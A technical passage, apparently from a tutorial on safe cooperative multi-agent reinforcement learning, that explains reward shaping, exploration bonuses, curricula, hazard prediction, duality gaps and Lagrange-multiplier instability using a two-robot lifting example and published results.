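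The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones, but it does not determine which one the team will learn. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game. Agent 1 chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and they receive 10 if the actions match and −10 if they differ. The risky branch is better on average only if they match more than 95% of the time. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of independent Q-learning agents, which learn a value for each of their own actions, in 100 runs of 100,000 episodes.

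| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best joint policy 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | The best joint policy 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours differing | The safe branch |
| Plain bonuses that favour differing | To choose different actions and lose 10 |

With the helpful potential, the agents were more likely to play the best joint policy after 2,000 episodes than the unshaped agents were at any point in training. The misleading potential noticeably hurt performance, but the agents still ended at an equilibrium of the original game. The plain bonuses created a new equilibrium because they gave a reward of 30 for reaching the state with different actions, which outweighed the loss of 10.

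### A temporary push

Potential-based shaping cannot change the penalty weight at which lifting stops paying. It lowers the value of every action in a state by $\Phi(s)$ and lowers the state's average value by the same amount, so

$$A_F(s,\mathbf a)=\big(Q(s,\mathbf a)-\Phi(s)\big)-\big(V(s)-\Phi(s)\big)=A(s,\mathbf a).$$

With an accurate critic, the actors receive the same expected update as before. If each robot lifts 20% of the time once it is beside the load, a shared penalty weight above 3.33 still makes lifting less likely.

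Shaping helps while the critic is still inaccurate. Suppose the robots have never lifted together and the critic's estimates are all zero. Without shaping, walking to the load has a temporal-difference error of zero, so the robots learn nothing from it. With shaping, the error is initially 9. If joint lifts never happen, the critic eventually learns a value of $-10$ beside the load, and the error for arriving falls to $9+0.9\times(-10)=0$. The robots therefore have to find the real reward before the error reaches zero.

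This agrees with another result that Devlin and Kudenko extended to teams. Given the same experience, a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly like an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as good initial value estimates. The gain may be modest in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that this shaping sped up learning only marginally on a simulated humanoid robot, although it was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms than ordinary bonuses.

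The designer also has to devise a potential function. Tumer's Counterfactual as Potential builds one from the counterfactual term of a difference reward, so it requires no task-specific knowledge and keeps the guarantee about equilibria.

### Keeping shaping out of the cost budget

A designer might want to shape the cost as well, for example by giving dangerous states a high potential so that the cost critic gets an earlier signal. By the same cancellation, the discounted cost becomes

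$$J_C^F=J_C-\Phi_C(s_0).$$

This shift preserves the ranking of policies but changes how their costs compare with the budget. If a team has a true cost of 25, a budget of 20 and a starting potential of 6, its shaped cost is 19, so the multiplier would fall even though the team is over budget.

A starting potential of zero fixes this only if the algorithm measures discounted cost, and many algorithms add up an episode's costs without discounting. In that case, if shaping uses $\gamma=0.9$, a team that spends 50 steps in a state with potential 10 lowers its measured cost by 1 per step, or 50 in all. The multiplier update should therefore always use the raw cost, whatever signal the critic and actors train on.

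If the designer multiplies the shaped cost by a changing multiplier, the potential also changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, show that the guarantees still hold if each state's potential keeps the value it had when the agent entered that state. Suppose the potential beside the load is 10 when the robots arrive and rises to 20 before they leave. Leaving must still subtract 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, subtracting 20 would make the round trip total $9-18=-9$ instead of 0.

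### Shaping advice with a centralised critic

A potential is needed only during training, so it can use information that the actors will not have afterwards. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2021) bases the potential on all the agents' observations and actions. Its method, SAM, adds the shaping term to each agent's reward and trains one centralised critic per agent. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the same approach alongside a single-agent version.

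One of their potentials depends on the agents' total distance from their targets. For the two robots, it could be

$$\phi=10\,e^{-0.5(d_A+d_B)},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their distances from the load in metres. With both robots two metres away, $\phi$ is 1.4. It rises to 3.7 when A reaches the load and to 10 when B joins it. The second arrival adds more than the first, which suits a task that needs both robots.

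Potentials that depend on actions come in two forms, called look-ahead and look-back:

$$F_t=\gamma\phi(s_{t+1},\mathbf a_{t+1})-\phi(s_t,\mathbf a_t),\qquad F_t=\phi(s_t,\mathbf a_t)-\gamma^{-1}\phi(s_{t-1},\mathbf a_{t-1}).$$

From time $t$ onwards, the look-ahead terms add up to $-\phi(s_t,\mathbf a_t)$. If stepping towards the load has a potential of 5 and stepping away has 0, shaping lowers the value of the helpful step by 5, which would discourage it. The algorithm therefore adds $\phi(s_t,\mathbf a_t)$ back when it updates the actor. The look-back terms add up to $-\gamma^{-1}\phi(s_{t-1},\mathbf a_{t-1})$, which the current action cannot change, so they need no correction.

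Xiao and colleagues prove that if training with SAM converges, it reaches a point where the gradient of the original objective is small, provided the critic is accurate. The guarantee is local, so it does not rule out training a team that never lifts. The proof also assumes a critic that is linear in known features, but the experiments used neural networks.

Xiao and colleagues applied SAM to MADDPG on three simulated tasks with sparse rewards. In one, each agent had to reach a different landmark, and the team lost reward for collisions. They assigned each agent its own landmark and based the potential on the agents' distances to their landmarks. Agents trained on the sparse reward alone did not learn to cover any of the landmarks, while agents with SAM learned to cover all of them. A version of the potential that also favoured moving in the right direction had the highest average score in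 all three tasks.

The lowest scores came from a method that spreads an episode's total reward evenly over its steps. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this hides when a collision happens. Spreading a safety penalty evenly over time may cause the same problem. The scores combine task reward and collision penalties, so the experiments do not show whether SAM made collisions rarer.

### Rewarding new observations

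Shaping by progress requires some idea of what progress looks like. An exploration bonus requires less, because it pays agents for seeing something new. Aydeniz and colleagues built their method, E2C (entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning), by adding such a bonus to MAPPO-Lagrangian. It has two versions:

- For simple observations, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has seen the observation in the episode. In an episode of 80 steps, a robot whose observation never changes earns about 5. A robot that sees something new at every step earns 80.
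- For detailed observations, which rarely repeat exactly, the bonus is $\log(D_k+1)$. Here $D_k$ is the distance from the new observation to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among those already stored. The bonus is zero if the agent has seen the same thing $k$ times and grows as the observation becomes more unusual.

Both versions encourage a wide spread of observations, or high observation entropy. PPO implementations often reward policy entropy instead, which measures how random the agent's actions are. This can conflict with safety. In the lifting task, policy entropy is highest when each robot lifts half the time, which is also when lone lifts are most common. An entropy bonus therefore pushes the robots away from both safe extremes, rarely lifting and nearly always lifting. A bonus for new observations does not require random actions.

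Aydeniz and colleagues tested this with six simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest in pairs without colliding. With a tight cost limit of 2, constrained MAPPO with policy entropy performed worst, because the agents kept breaking the limit and their multipliers kept growing. Without the entropy bonus, the same algorithm had slightly lower cost than E2C but earned much less task reward. When a point needed four rovers and the limit was looser, both versions without E2C's bonus learned something, but E2C still earned more.

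### How far the bonus helped

In larger tasks with six to ten rovers, the team received its reward only at the end of the episode, and three or four rovers had to observe a point together. Over ten runs per method, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO and incurred about half the cost. E2C has both a constraint and a bonus, so this comparison does not separate their effects. The test with six rovers is better evidence for the bonus because it includes constrained teams without the bonus.

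The version with a team constraint did better than the version with individual constraints as the number of rovers grew, including in the hardest test, which had ten rovers and required four at each point. Its joint cost critic can use information about every rover, whereas the individual version estimates each agent's cost from local information. The individual version also divides the limit equally among agents, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

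The particle tasks had three cooperating agents, a learning adversary, and a cost for collisions. In one task, all the constrained methods eventually performed about equally well, but E2C with a team constraint peaked in roughly half as many steps as the constrained methods without E2C's bonus. In the other two tasks, the constrained agents without the bonus explored too little early in training, so they stood still to avoid collisions and failed the task. The E2C agents moved, earned more reward and kept costs low, and the type of constraint made no significant difference.

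The E2C agents in the particle tasks trained on the exploration bonus alone. Their success shows that looking for new observations was a good substitute for pursuing these particular goals, but not how to balance the bonus against a task reward.

In the MuJoCo experiments, E2C added the bonus to the task reward with a weight of 0.3. Two agents controlled either an ant that had to avoid walls and stay upright or a half-cheetah that had to avoid moving bombs. E2C achieved higher returns and lower costs than the constrained baselines on both tasks.

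A novelty bonus can change the best policy because it is not a difference of potentials. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 at every step adds 10 to the discounted return, as much as lifting the load immediately. A weight of 0.3 reduces this to 3. E2C counts observations within each episode, so its bonus does not fade as training goes on. Once the team succeeds regularly, the designer can reduce the weight, then continue training on the task reward and cost alone.

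*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts exploration bonuses into a potential-based form that leaves the set of best policies unchanged. In two small grid worlds, the conversion stopped an agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. Both tests used a single agent, so they do not show whether the conversion helps a team coordinate.

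Novelty bonuses also do not reliably lead agents to cooperate. A tipped load may be as new to the robots as a lifted one. The bonus can get them to explore, but it does not favour lifting together over lifting alone.

### Practising before the penalty applies

If the penalty is what discourages early attempts, the designer can postpone it. Shi, Liu and Peng (2022), in *CURO*, do this with a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that become gradually harder:

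1. Train the team on the real task and confirm that it fails.
2. Remove or reduce the penalty for failed coordination and train until the team has learned the easier task.
3. Start again on the real task with the learned networks. If the algorithm reuses old data, start with the stored experience too.
4. If the team still fails, train on a version with a larger penalty and try again.

The lifting example shows why this can work. Without a penalty, robots that start at a lift probability of 0.2 soon lift more than half the time, and from then on no shared penalty can make them lift less. Practice without a penalty is less effective after a collapse, because robots that have almost stopped lifting recover very slowly. Reloading actors saved before the collapse would be quicker.

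Shi and colleagues tested the method with five random seeds. In a predator-prey task with eight predators, a catch earned a reward of 10 and a lone attempt incurred a penalty of 2. QMIX alone earned nothing, but QMIX with the curriculum solved the task, as did WQMIX, a variant that gives more weight to good joint actions. When they used 16 predators and required three for each catch, only the team with the curriculum succeeded.

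On four StarCraft maps where the penalty for losing a unit was as large as the reward for destroying an enemy unit, ordinary QMIX learned nothing useful. With the curriculum, QMIX won nearly every battle on all four maps. It also lost fewer units than QMIX trained without the penalty, so the team learned caution once the penalty returned. In these and the predator-prey tasks, a single practice stage without the penalty was enough.

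The closest evidence for centralised-critic teams comes from Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Shi and colleagues multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30, or by 100 for a walking robot, and used a curriculum that began most training with the ordinary penalty. The curriculum greatly improved HATRPO, a trust-region method that updates agents in sequence, on all four robots. It helped the related method HAPPO on most of them but made no difference on one half-cheetah.

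In both predator-prey tasks, the curriculum worked less well when the team kept its networks but not its stored experience. Old successes keep the value estimates from collapsing when penalties return. The stored rewards still reflect the practice penalty, but an algorithm that records reward and cost separately can recompute $r-\lambda c$ with the new weight. PPO-based methods discard old data, so they can transfer only the networks.

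### Tightening the budget gradually

Under a cost constraint, starting with a loose budget and tightening it later is the equivalent of postponing the penalty. Shi and colleagues varied a penalty, not a budget, so their results support this schedule only by analogy.

| Budget per attempt | Lift probabilities within budget |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any |
| 0.4 | Below 0.28 or above 0.72 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.11 or above 0.89 |
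| 0.1 | Below 0.05 or above 0.95 |

At a budget of 0.5, the limit never applies, so a multiplier that starts at zero stays at zero. Once the budget drops below 0.5, the feasible policies split into a cautious group and a competent one, and the penalty pushes the robots towards whichever group is closer. The first cut to the budget therefore matters most, and the designer should base its timing on the team's success rate instead of a fixed number of steps.

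A multiplier that rises slowly can give the robots some time to practise without a schedule. At a lift probability of 0.2, their cost is 0.32. With a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.011 per update and takes about 300 updates to reach the level at which lifting is no longer worthwhile. A team that learns to coordinate before then needs no extra help. For a slower team, the designer can loosen the initial budget or reduce the multiplier's step size.

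Both approaches allow more violations early in training. This is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on real robots.

### Learning from the best possible outcome

Agents can avoid relative overgeneralisation more directly if they stop averaging over teammates' mistakes. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) have each agent judge an action by the best result it could lead to. They illustrate the problem with a game that gives a reward of 3 if both agents choose action A, $-6$ if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner that chooses among three actions at random, A averages $-3$ and each alternative averages $-2$. Judged by its best outcome, A is worth 3 and each alternative is worth 0, however the partner behaves.

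In longer tasks, an agent does not know which outcomes are possible. The method, MaxMax Q-learning (MMQ), estimates them from experience. Each agent trains two networks to predict a low and a high value for every feature of the next state, at the 5th and 95th percentiles. It draws candidate states from between these values, adds the state that actually followed, and updates its value estimate towards

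$$\max_{s'\in\hat{\mathcal S}}\Big(\hat R(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'_i}Q_i(s',a'_i)\Big),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal S}$ is the set of candidates and $\hat R$ is a learned reward model. The first maximum assumes that teammates do their part, and the second that the agent then acts well itself.

Zhu and colleagues tested MMQ on tasks in which two agents had to enter a target area together and lost reward if only one entered. They used eight seeds and 15 sampled states per update.

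| Task | MMQ's return | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.2 for entering alone | −15.7 | −19.1 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for entering alone | −18.0 | −50.1 |
| Three agents | −34.8 | −45.5 |
| Half-cheetah | −134.1 | −135.7 |

The larger penalty barely affected MMQ but stopped most of the other methods from learning. On the half-cheetah, the difference was well within the variation between runs.

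MMQ trains each agent separately, without a centralised critic. A designer with a joint-action critic could apply the same idea by evaluating an agent's action alongside the best matching actions of its teammates, as the Pareto actor-critic method of Christianos and colleagues does.

Optimistic agents are a safety risk because they treat every bad outcome as avoidable. Zhu and colleagues derive MMQ for deterministic environments, though it also did well in a stochastic version of one simple game. If the load tips 10% of the time even when both robots lift, an agent that considers only the best outcome will ignore that risk. A safer design would restrict optimism to the task reward and use ordinary averages for the cost critic and multiplier.

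### Predicting hazards before they happen

Some attempts fail because the agents do not know what their teammates are about to do. Co2PO, the method of Patel and Truong, tries to prevent such failures with short messages. At each step:

1. Every agent predicts from its own observation whether it will incur a cost above 0.1 within the next few steps.
2. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of its state, a learned description of its intentions, a signal for whether to yield and the predicted risk.
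3. Each agent reads up to three messages from teammates whose state summaries are most similar to its own.
4. Each actor chooses an action from its own observation and these messages.

The hazard predictor learns from the costs that actually followed, and agents receive a small penalty for posting. The threshold adjusts automatically so that agents post on about 5% of steps. If they have recently posted on 25% of steps, for example, the threshold rises by $0.05\times(0.25-0.05)=0.01$. Separate centralised critics estimate reward and cost, and a multiplier enforces the cost budget.

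The actors need these messages at run time, so Co2PO suits only teams that can communicate. This differs from execution in which each agent acts only on its own observations.

Patel and Truong ran three seeds on seven tasks with a cost budget of 25. In four of the tasks, the agents controlled the joints of an ant or half-cheetah with a velocity limit. The table gives averages or ranges over these four tasks. Feasible return is the best return among checkpoints that met the budget.

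| Measure | Co2PO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible return | 1,709 | 1,593 |
| Final cost | 12.3 | 1.5 |
| Highest average cost at a checkpoint | 126 to 154 | 3 to 4 |
| Test episodes over budget | 29% to 45% | 0% |
| Steps before first meeting the budget | 1.6 to 2.8 million | 16,000 |

Co2PO earned about 7% more reward but exceeded the cost budget for much of training. Predicting hazards did not make early exploration safe. The method used more of the allowed cost and took longer to bring it under control.

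The remaining three tasks required agents to navigate to several goals. Every method had zero cost on one of these tasks, and none met the budget on the other two. The results therefore do not yet show that Co2PO can make a difficult navigation task safe.

Removing the blackboard erased almost all of the gain over MAPPO-Lagrangian. Feasible return fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on a half-cheetah and from 1,468 to 1,365 on an ant. Posting at every step also lowered feasible return. Badly timed messages were worse than none. On the ant, keeping the messages but no longer training the hazard predictor gave the worst result, with feasible return dropping to 566 and the final cost rising above the budget.

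Looking further ahead generally helped. When the predictor covered only the current step, the final cost in the velocity tasks averaged 19.3. Looking three, five and eight steps ahead gave 12.3, 16.3 and 9.4, with slightly higher returns each time. The costs did not fall steadily and come from three seeds, so they support looking ahead but don't show which distance is best.

### Choosing a remedy

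The right choice depends on where the team gets stuck.

| Failure | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rarely reach the place where the task begins | Potential-based shaping or shaping advice | The push fades before they find the reward |
| Agents stand still, and the designer has no good measure of progress | Bonus for new observations | Exploring becomes better than finishing |
| Penalties arrive before agents have learned to coordinate | Practice without the penalty, or a loose budget at first | More violations early in training |
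| Teammates' mistakes make a good joint action look bad | Optimistic updates for task reward | Agents ignore dangers they cannot control |
| Agents attempt the task but surprise one another | Hazard prediction and messages | The team depends on communication |

A team may need more than one of these. If the robots stay away from the load and also rarely lift when they reach it, a potential can bring them to it, but they will still need practice without the penalty to learn to lift together.

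## When training fails to settle

Some training runs never stop swinging between reckless and overcautious behaviour. In others, the multiplier rises indefinitely. There are three common causes. The team may need a shared source of randomness that its actors lack. The cost limit may be impossible to meet, or may forbid every violation. Finally, the actors and the multiplier may keep overshooting as they respond to each other. Tuning the step sizes helps mainly with overshooting, so the designer should identify the cause before changing them.

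### What a multiplier can find

For a given multiplier $\lambda$ and budget $d$, the best score that any policy can reach is

$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big].$$

A policy within the budget has $J_C\le d$, so the penalty term never lowers its score below its reward. Every $g(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the reward the team can earn within its budget. Adjusting the multiplier amounts to searching for the lowest of these bounds, the dual value. The duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the best reward a policy can earn within the budget.

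In the route problem, the fast route scores $5-\lambda$ and the slow one $3+\lambda$. The higher score is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where both equal 4. Taking the fast route half the time also earns 4 on average and stays within the budget, so the duality gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for single agents if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. Their proof describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by a single policy. The result still nearly holds for neural network policies if the network can closely imitate any policy. If the network's action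 probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state, its visiting frequencies are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.001 grows to at most 0.1.

### Two robots without a shared coin

The mixing step can fail for a team. Suppose the team now incurs a cost of 1 whenever either robot lifts, because a moving arm endangers people nearby, and the budget is 0.5. The reward is still 10 if both lift and 0 otherwise.

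| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always lift | 10 | 1 |
| Neither ever lifts | 0 | 0 |
| Each lifts independently half the time | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Each lifts independently 29.3% of the time | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Both follow one coin toss | 5 | 0.5 |

The fourth row is the best that independent robots can do. If they lift with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the budget requires $(1-p)(1-q)\ge0.5$. Write $u=1-p$ and $v=1-q$. On the edge of the budget $uv=0.5$, so

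$$pq=1-u-v+uv=1.5-(u+v).$$

This is largest when $u=v=\sqrt{0.5}$, which gives $p=q\approx0.293$ and a reward of 0.86.

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the score is linear in each robot's own lifting probability, so one of the best joint policies is always deterministic. Lifting together scores $10-\lambda/2$, never lifting scores $\lambda/2$, and one robot lifting alone scores $-\lambda/2$. The largest of these scores is lowest at $\lambda=10$, where it equals 5. This is the dual value, so the duality gap is about 4.14.

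The robots' best response is to always lift when the multiplier is below 10 and never lift when it is above 10. With a step size of 1 and a multiplier of 9.75, the robots lift, their cost is 0.5 over budget, and the multiplier rises to 10.25. They then stop lifting, their cost falls to 0.5 under budget, and the multiplier returns to 9.75, so the cycle repeats forever.

The route problem has a similar jump at a multiplier of 1, but the swing is harmless there because averaging the robot's two policies gives the half-and-half policy, which is the solution. Averaging the lifting robots' policies makes each robot lift independently half the time, which exceeds the budget and earns only 2.5.

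Smaller policy updates do not solve this. Each robot's gain from lifting is $10q-\lambda(1-q)$, where $q$ is its teammate's lifting probability. At $q=0.293$ and $\lambda=4.14$ the gain is zero, so the best independent policy is an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If both robots lift with probability 0.3 instead, the gain is 0.1 and training raises the probability further, while at 0.28 the gain is $-0.18$ and training lowers it further. Near this point, no choice of step sizes makes the plain multiplier update settle. Adding a proportional term, as in a PID controller, can hold the robots there, but its coefficient must be above about 14, according to a linear approximation with small steps.

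### How general the gap is

Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues noticed that randomising to satisfy a team's resource limit can cause miscoordination. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) later proved in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the duality gap can be positive, and worked out how it affects training.

They add the agents' independence to the problem as a set of quadratic equations. For the robots, independence means that

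$$\Pr(\text{both lift})\,\Pr(\text{neither lifts})=\Pr(\text{only A lifts})\,\Pr(\text{only B lifts}).$$

With a shared coin, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0. These equations make the set of possible visiting frequencies non-convex, and Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for such problems.

In one example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward when their choices match. One constraint requires them to match on 0 often enough, and another requires the same for 1. The best return for agents acting independently is 1.25, while the dual value is 2. In simulation, the multiplier method alternated between both agents always choosing 0 and both always choosing 1, each of which violates one constraint.

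Chen and colleagues also bound the multiplier method's reward shortfall and constraint violation after $T$ iterations. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, but the bound on constraint violation also includes twice the duality gap, which further training does not reduce.

The gap is positive only if every best joint policy requires the agents to coordinate their randomisation. In the original lifting task, where a robot incurred a cost only when it lifted alone, always lifting together is best and safe, so there is no gap. If robots in that task stop lifting, the designer should check for relative overgeneralisation instead.

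### Supplying the coin

*A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian) proves that the gap is zero for teams whose members see different things. This theorem is consistent with the result above because it lets the team draw one complete joint policy at random before it starts, and every agent then follows its part of that policy. For the lifting robots, this draw is the shared coin. A related preprint, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023), states the theorem for agents that randomise independently. The one-step lifting task is a counterexample to that version, so designers should rely on the published one.

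Drawing only once satisfies the budget only on average over draws, because half of the teams would always lift, with a cost of 1 on every attempt. Drawing again for each attempt is usually better, and the robots can do this without communicating if the designer gives them the same list of random numbers beforehand. The designer can save versions of the team from both sides of the swing and have every robot use the shared number to pick the same version.

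When the task repeats, the robots can follow a schedule instead of flipping a coin. If they lift on every second attempt, they earn 5 per attempt on average, at an average cost of 0.5. *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games* uses a related idea. Its agents solve the penalised game for the current multiplier, simulate the result and update the multiplier. The solution is the whole time-varying sequence of policies, not just the last one.

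If running the saved versions in a coordinated mixture meets the budget and earns much more reward than the best single version, the team was missing a shared signal.

### Training without a multiplier

If the agents cannot share a signal, the designer can drop the multiplier. Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that checks the limits at every iteration. If the policy breaks a limit, the agents update to improve that cost, and otherwise they update to increase reward. In the matching example, the algorithm came close to the best independent policy from all five starting points and met both limits after about 2,500 iterations.

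The algorithm has its own weakness, because each agent follows its own advantage and the sum of these advantages can differ from the advantage of the joint action. For lifting together, the difference in reward advantage is $10(1-p)(1-q)$. Under a policy where neither robot lifts, this equals the entire reward of 10, so the guarantee is of little use there. Chen and colleagues gave a second example in which their algorithm never satisfied the limit from certain starting points, while the multiplier method found the best policy in one iteration.

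*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) studies a wider class of problems that can also have a duality gap. Its algorithm solves a constrained problem for each agent while the others stay fixed, then makes the change that most improves the joint policy. It guarantees safety during exploration and converges to a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium could be one in which the agents never lift.

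### Limits that no policy can meet

A multiplier also fails to settle if no policy can meet the budget. Suppose the lowest cost any policy can achieve is 0.2, the budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.05. The multiplier then rises by at least 0.005 per update and reaches 50 within 10,000 updates. If the algorithm divides its objective by $1+\lambda$, the task reward then has a weight of about 2%.

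If no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier rises steadily while cost stays flat above the budget, unlike the pattern in a duality gap. The designer can check for this by training a team to minimise cost alone. If the lowest cost it reaches is still above the budget, the designer probably needs to loosen the budget or change the task, though training may also have missed a safer policy.

A budget that is barely achievable can cause trouble too. Khan and Subramanian bound the best multiplier using a policy that stays under budget by some margin. In terms of reward, the bound is

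$$\lambda^*\le\frac{\text{highest possible reward}-\text{reward of the safe policy}}{\text{margin}}.$$

For robots that never lift, the margin is 0.5 and the bound is $10/0.5=20$, compared with an actual best multiplier of 10. With a margin of 0.01, the bound would be 1,000. Any cap on the multiplier has to be at least as high as the value the task needs.

How much margin a solution requires depends partly on whether the players share the same limits. *On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) studies when players who can coordinate their choices have a feasible joint policy that no player can profitably change while staying feasible. A strong version of Slater's condition is necessary if each player has its own limit that depends on everyone's actions, but a much weaker condition is enough if all players share the same limits. This favours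 a single team constraint when the requirement allows it.

### A limit of zero

Limits that forbid every violation are a special case. A team may be able to meet them, but the multiplier still never comes down. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, explain why. Let $h(x)$ be positive when state $x$ is unsafe. With a budget of zero, the slope that drives the multiplier is

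$$\sum_{k\ge0}\max\{h(x^k),0\}\ \ge\ 0.$$

When the constraint allows no violations, the update to the multiplier can be zero but never negative, so every violation raises the multiplier permanently. In the original lifting task, robots that each lift 99% of the time still tip the load on about 2% of attempts. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier would rise by about 1 every 1,000 updates. As it rises, the part of the policy gradient that comes from violations grows, and training becomes unstable.

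A small positive budget would let the multiplier fall again, at the price of allowing rare violations. Zhang and colleagues avoid the multiplier altogether. Their method, Def-MARL, uses the epigraph form of the problem. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total task cost, such as travel time, which is the negative of task reward. Let $h(\pi)$ be the worst violation, with negative values for spare margin. The method introduces a target $z$ for task cost and solves

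$$\min_z z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\max\{h(\pi),\,J(\pi)-z\}\le0.$$

The inner problem is to find a policy that best satisfies both safety and the target. The outer problem is to find the most ambitious target for which this succeeds. The table lists three routes. The last three columns give the larger of $h$ and $J-z$, and training picks the route with the lowest value.

| Route | Time $J$ | Worst violation $h$ | $z=5$ | $z=6$ | $z=12$ |
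|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Slow | 9 | −2 | 4 | 3 | −2 |

At $z=5$ every value is positive, so no safe route is quick enough to meet the target. At $z=6$ the middle route, which is the correct answer, reaches zero. At $z=12$ the target is so easy that the slow route scores best, which is why the outer search matters.

The target shifts the task cost but does not multiply any term, so changing it does not magnify the gradient. During centralised training, the actors learn to act for a given target. At run time, the agents search for the smallest safe target. They can divide this search because the team's worst violation is the largest of the agents' individual worst violations, and each agent can estimate its own from local information. The method lets agents exchange messages with neighbours, so it needs more than private observations.

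Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks, using the same settings for each. It was as safe as the most cautious comparison methods and performed as well as the most aggressive ones, which violated safety constraints. They then flew small Crazyflie drones on two collaborative tasks, one of which was to keep a moving target in view. Def-MARL completed both tasks safely in every trial. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, sometimes got stuck or acted unsafely.

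The method's problem statement assumes that the current state and actions fully determine the next state. If a load sometimes tips by chance, no policy can guarantee zero violations, and the designer has to go back to limiting the probability of violations.

### States where it is already too late

A team may be unable to meet a limit from some states but able to from others. Suppose two robots drive straight towards each other at 2 metres per second, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so each needs 2 metres to stop. If they are 3 metres apart, a collision is unavoidable, even though they have incurred no cost yet. Penalising their last actions is pointless, so the team has to learn not to enter such states.

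*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) builds this into training by looking for a controlled invariant set, a set of states in which the agents always have some joint action that keeps them inside it. The state where the two robots are 5 metres apart at this speed can belong to such a set, but only if both will brake. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on what teammates can be relied on to do.

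Their theoretical algorithm identifies the set during learning and improves the agents' policies subject to staying safe at every state. They prove that it converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the result alone without breaking the constraint. MADAC (multi-agent dual actor-critic) approximates the algorithm with neural networks. On safe multi-agent benchmarks, it earned much higher reward than existing methods, with fewer violations. The proof covers the theoretical algorithm, not MADAC. As with Alatur and colleagues' method, the team can still reach an equilibrium in which it does too little.

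### When actors and multiplier overshoot

Training can swing even if the limit is achievable and there is no duality gap. In the route problem, let $p$ be the probability of taking the fast route. The score is

$$3+2p-\lambda(2p-1),$$

so gradient training moves $p$ in proportion to $2-2\lambda$ and the multiplier in proportion to $2p-1$. The solution is $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. If the multiplier is below 1, $p$ keeps rising even after the robot exceeds its budget. The multiplier then climbs past 1 and keeps climbing until $p$ falls below one half, by which time $p$ is falling too fast to stop there.

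With both step sizes at 0.05 and simultaneous updates, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update and doubles after about 140 updates. Adding a proportional term with a coefficient of 0.1 makes the distance shrink at about the same rate. The lifting robots needed a much larger coefficient of 14, so if mild damping stops a swing, overshooting probably caused it.

The usual theoretical remedy is timescale separation, which RCPO achieves by updating the multiplier slowly. Paternain and colleagues use their duality result to show that such methods reach the optimum for single agents under mild conditions. Khan and Subramanian extend the approach to centralised training of teams.

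This separation does not guarantee that the last policy is good. In the route problem, a policy that adapts fully still jumps whenever the multiplier crosses 1. Chen and colleagues' theorem applies to a policy picked at random from the whole run, and its bounds hold on average over that pick. The designer should therefore measure cost and reward for each saved policy instead of automatically deploying the final one.

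### Multipliers without a central server

When no central server can adjust a common multiplier, each agent keeps its own copy, and the copies may drift apart. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) bounds how much the penalised objective can change when the multipliers and the policy change. The bound has one term for the difference between multipliers and another for the difference in visiting frequencies, and the second term grows with the size of the multipliers. Small inaccuracies in the policy network therefore matter more when the multipliers are large. The paper uses this result to bound the duality gap for policies with limited parameters.

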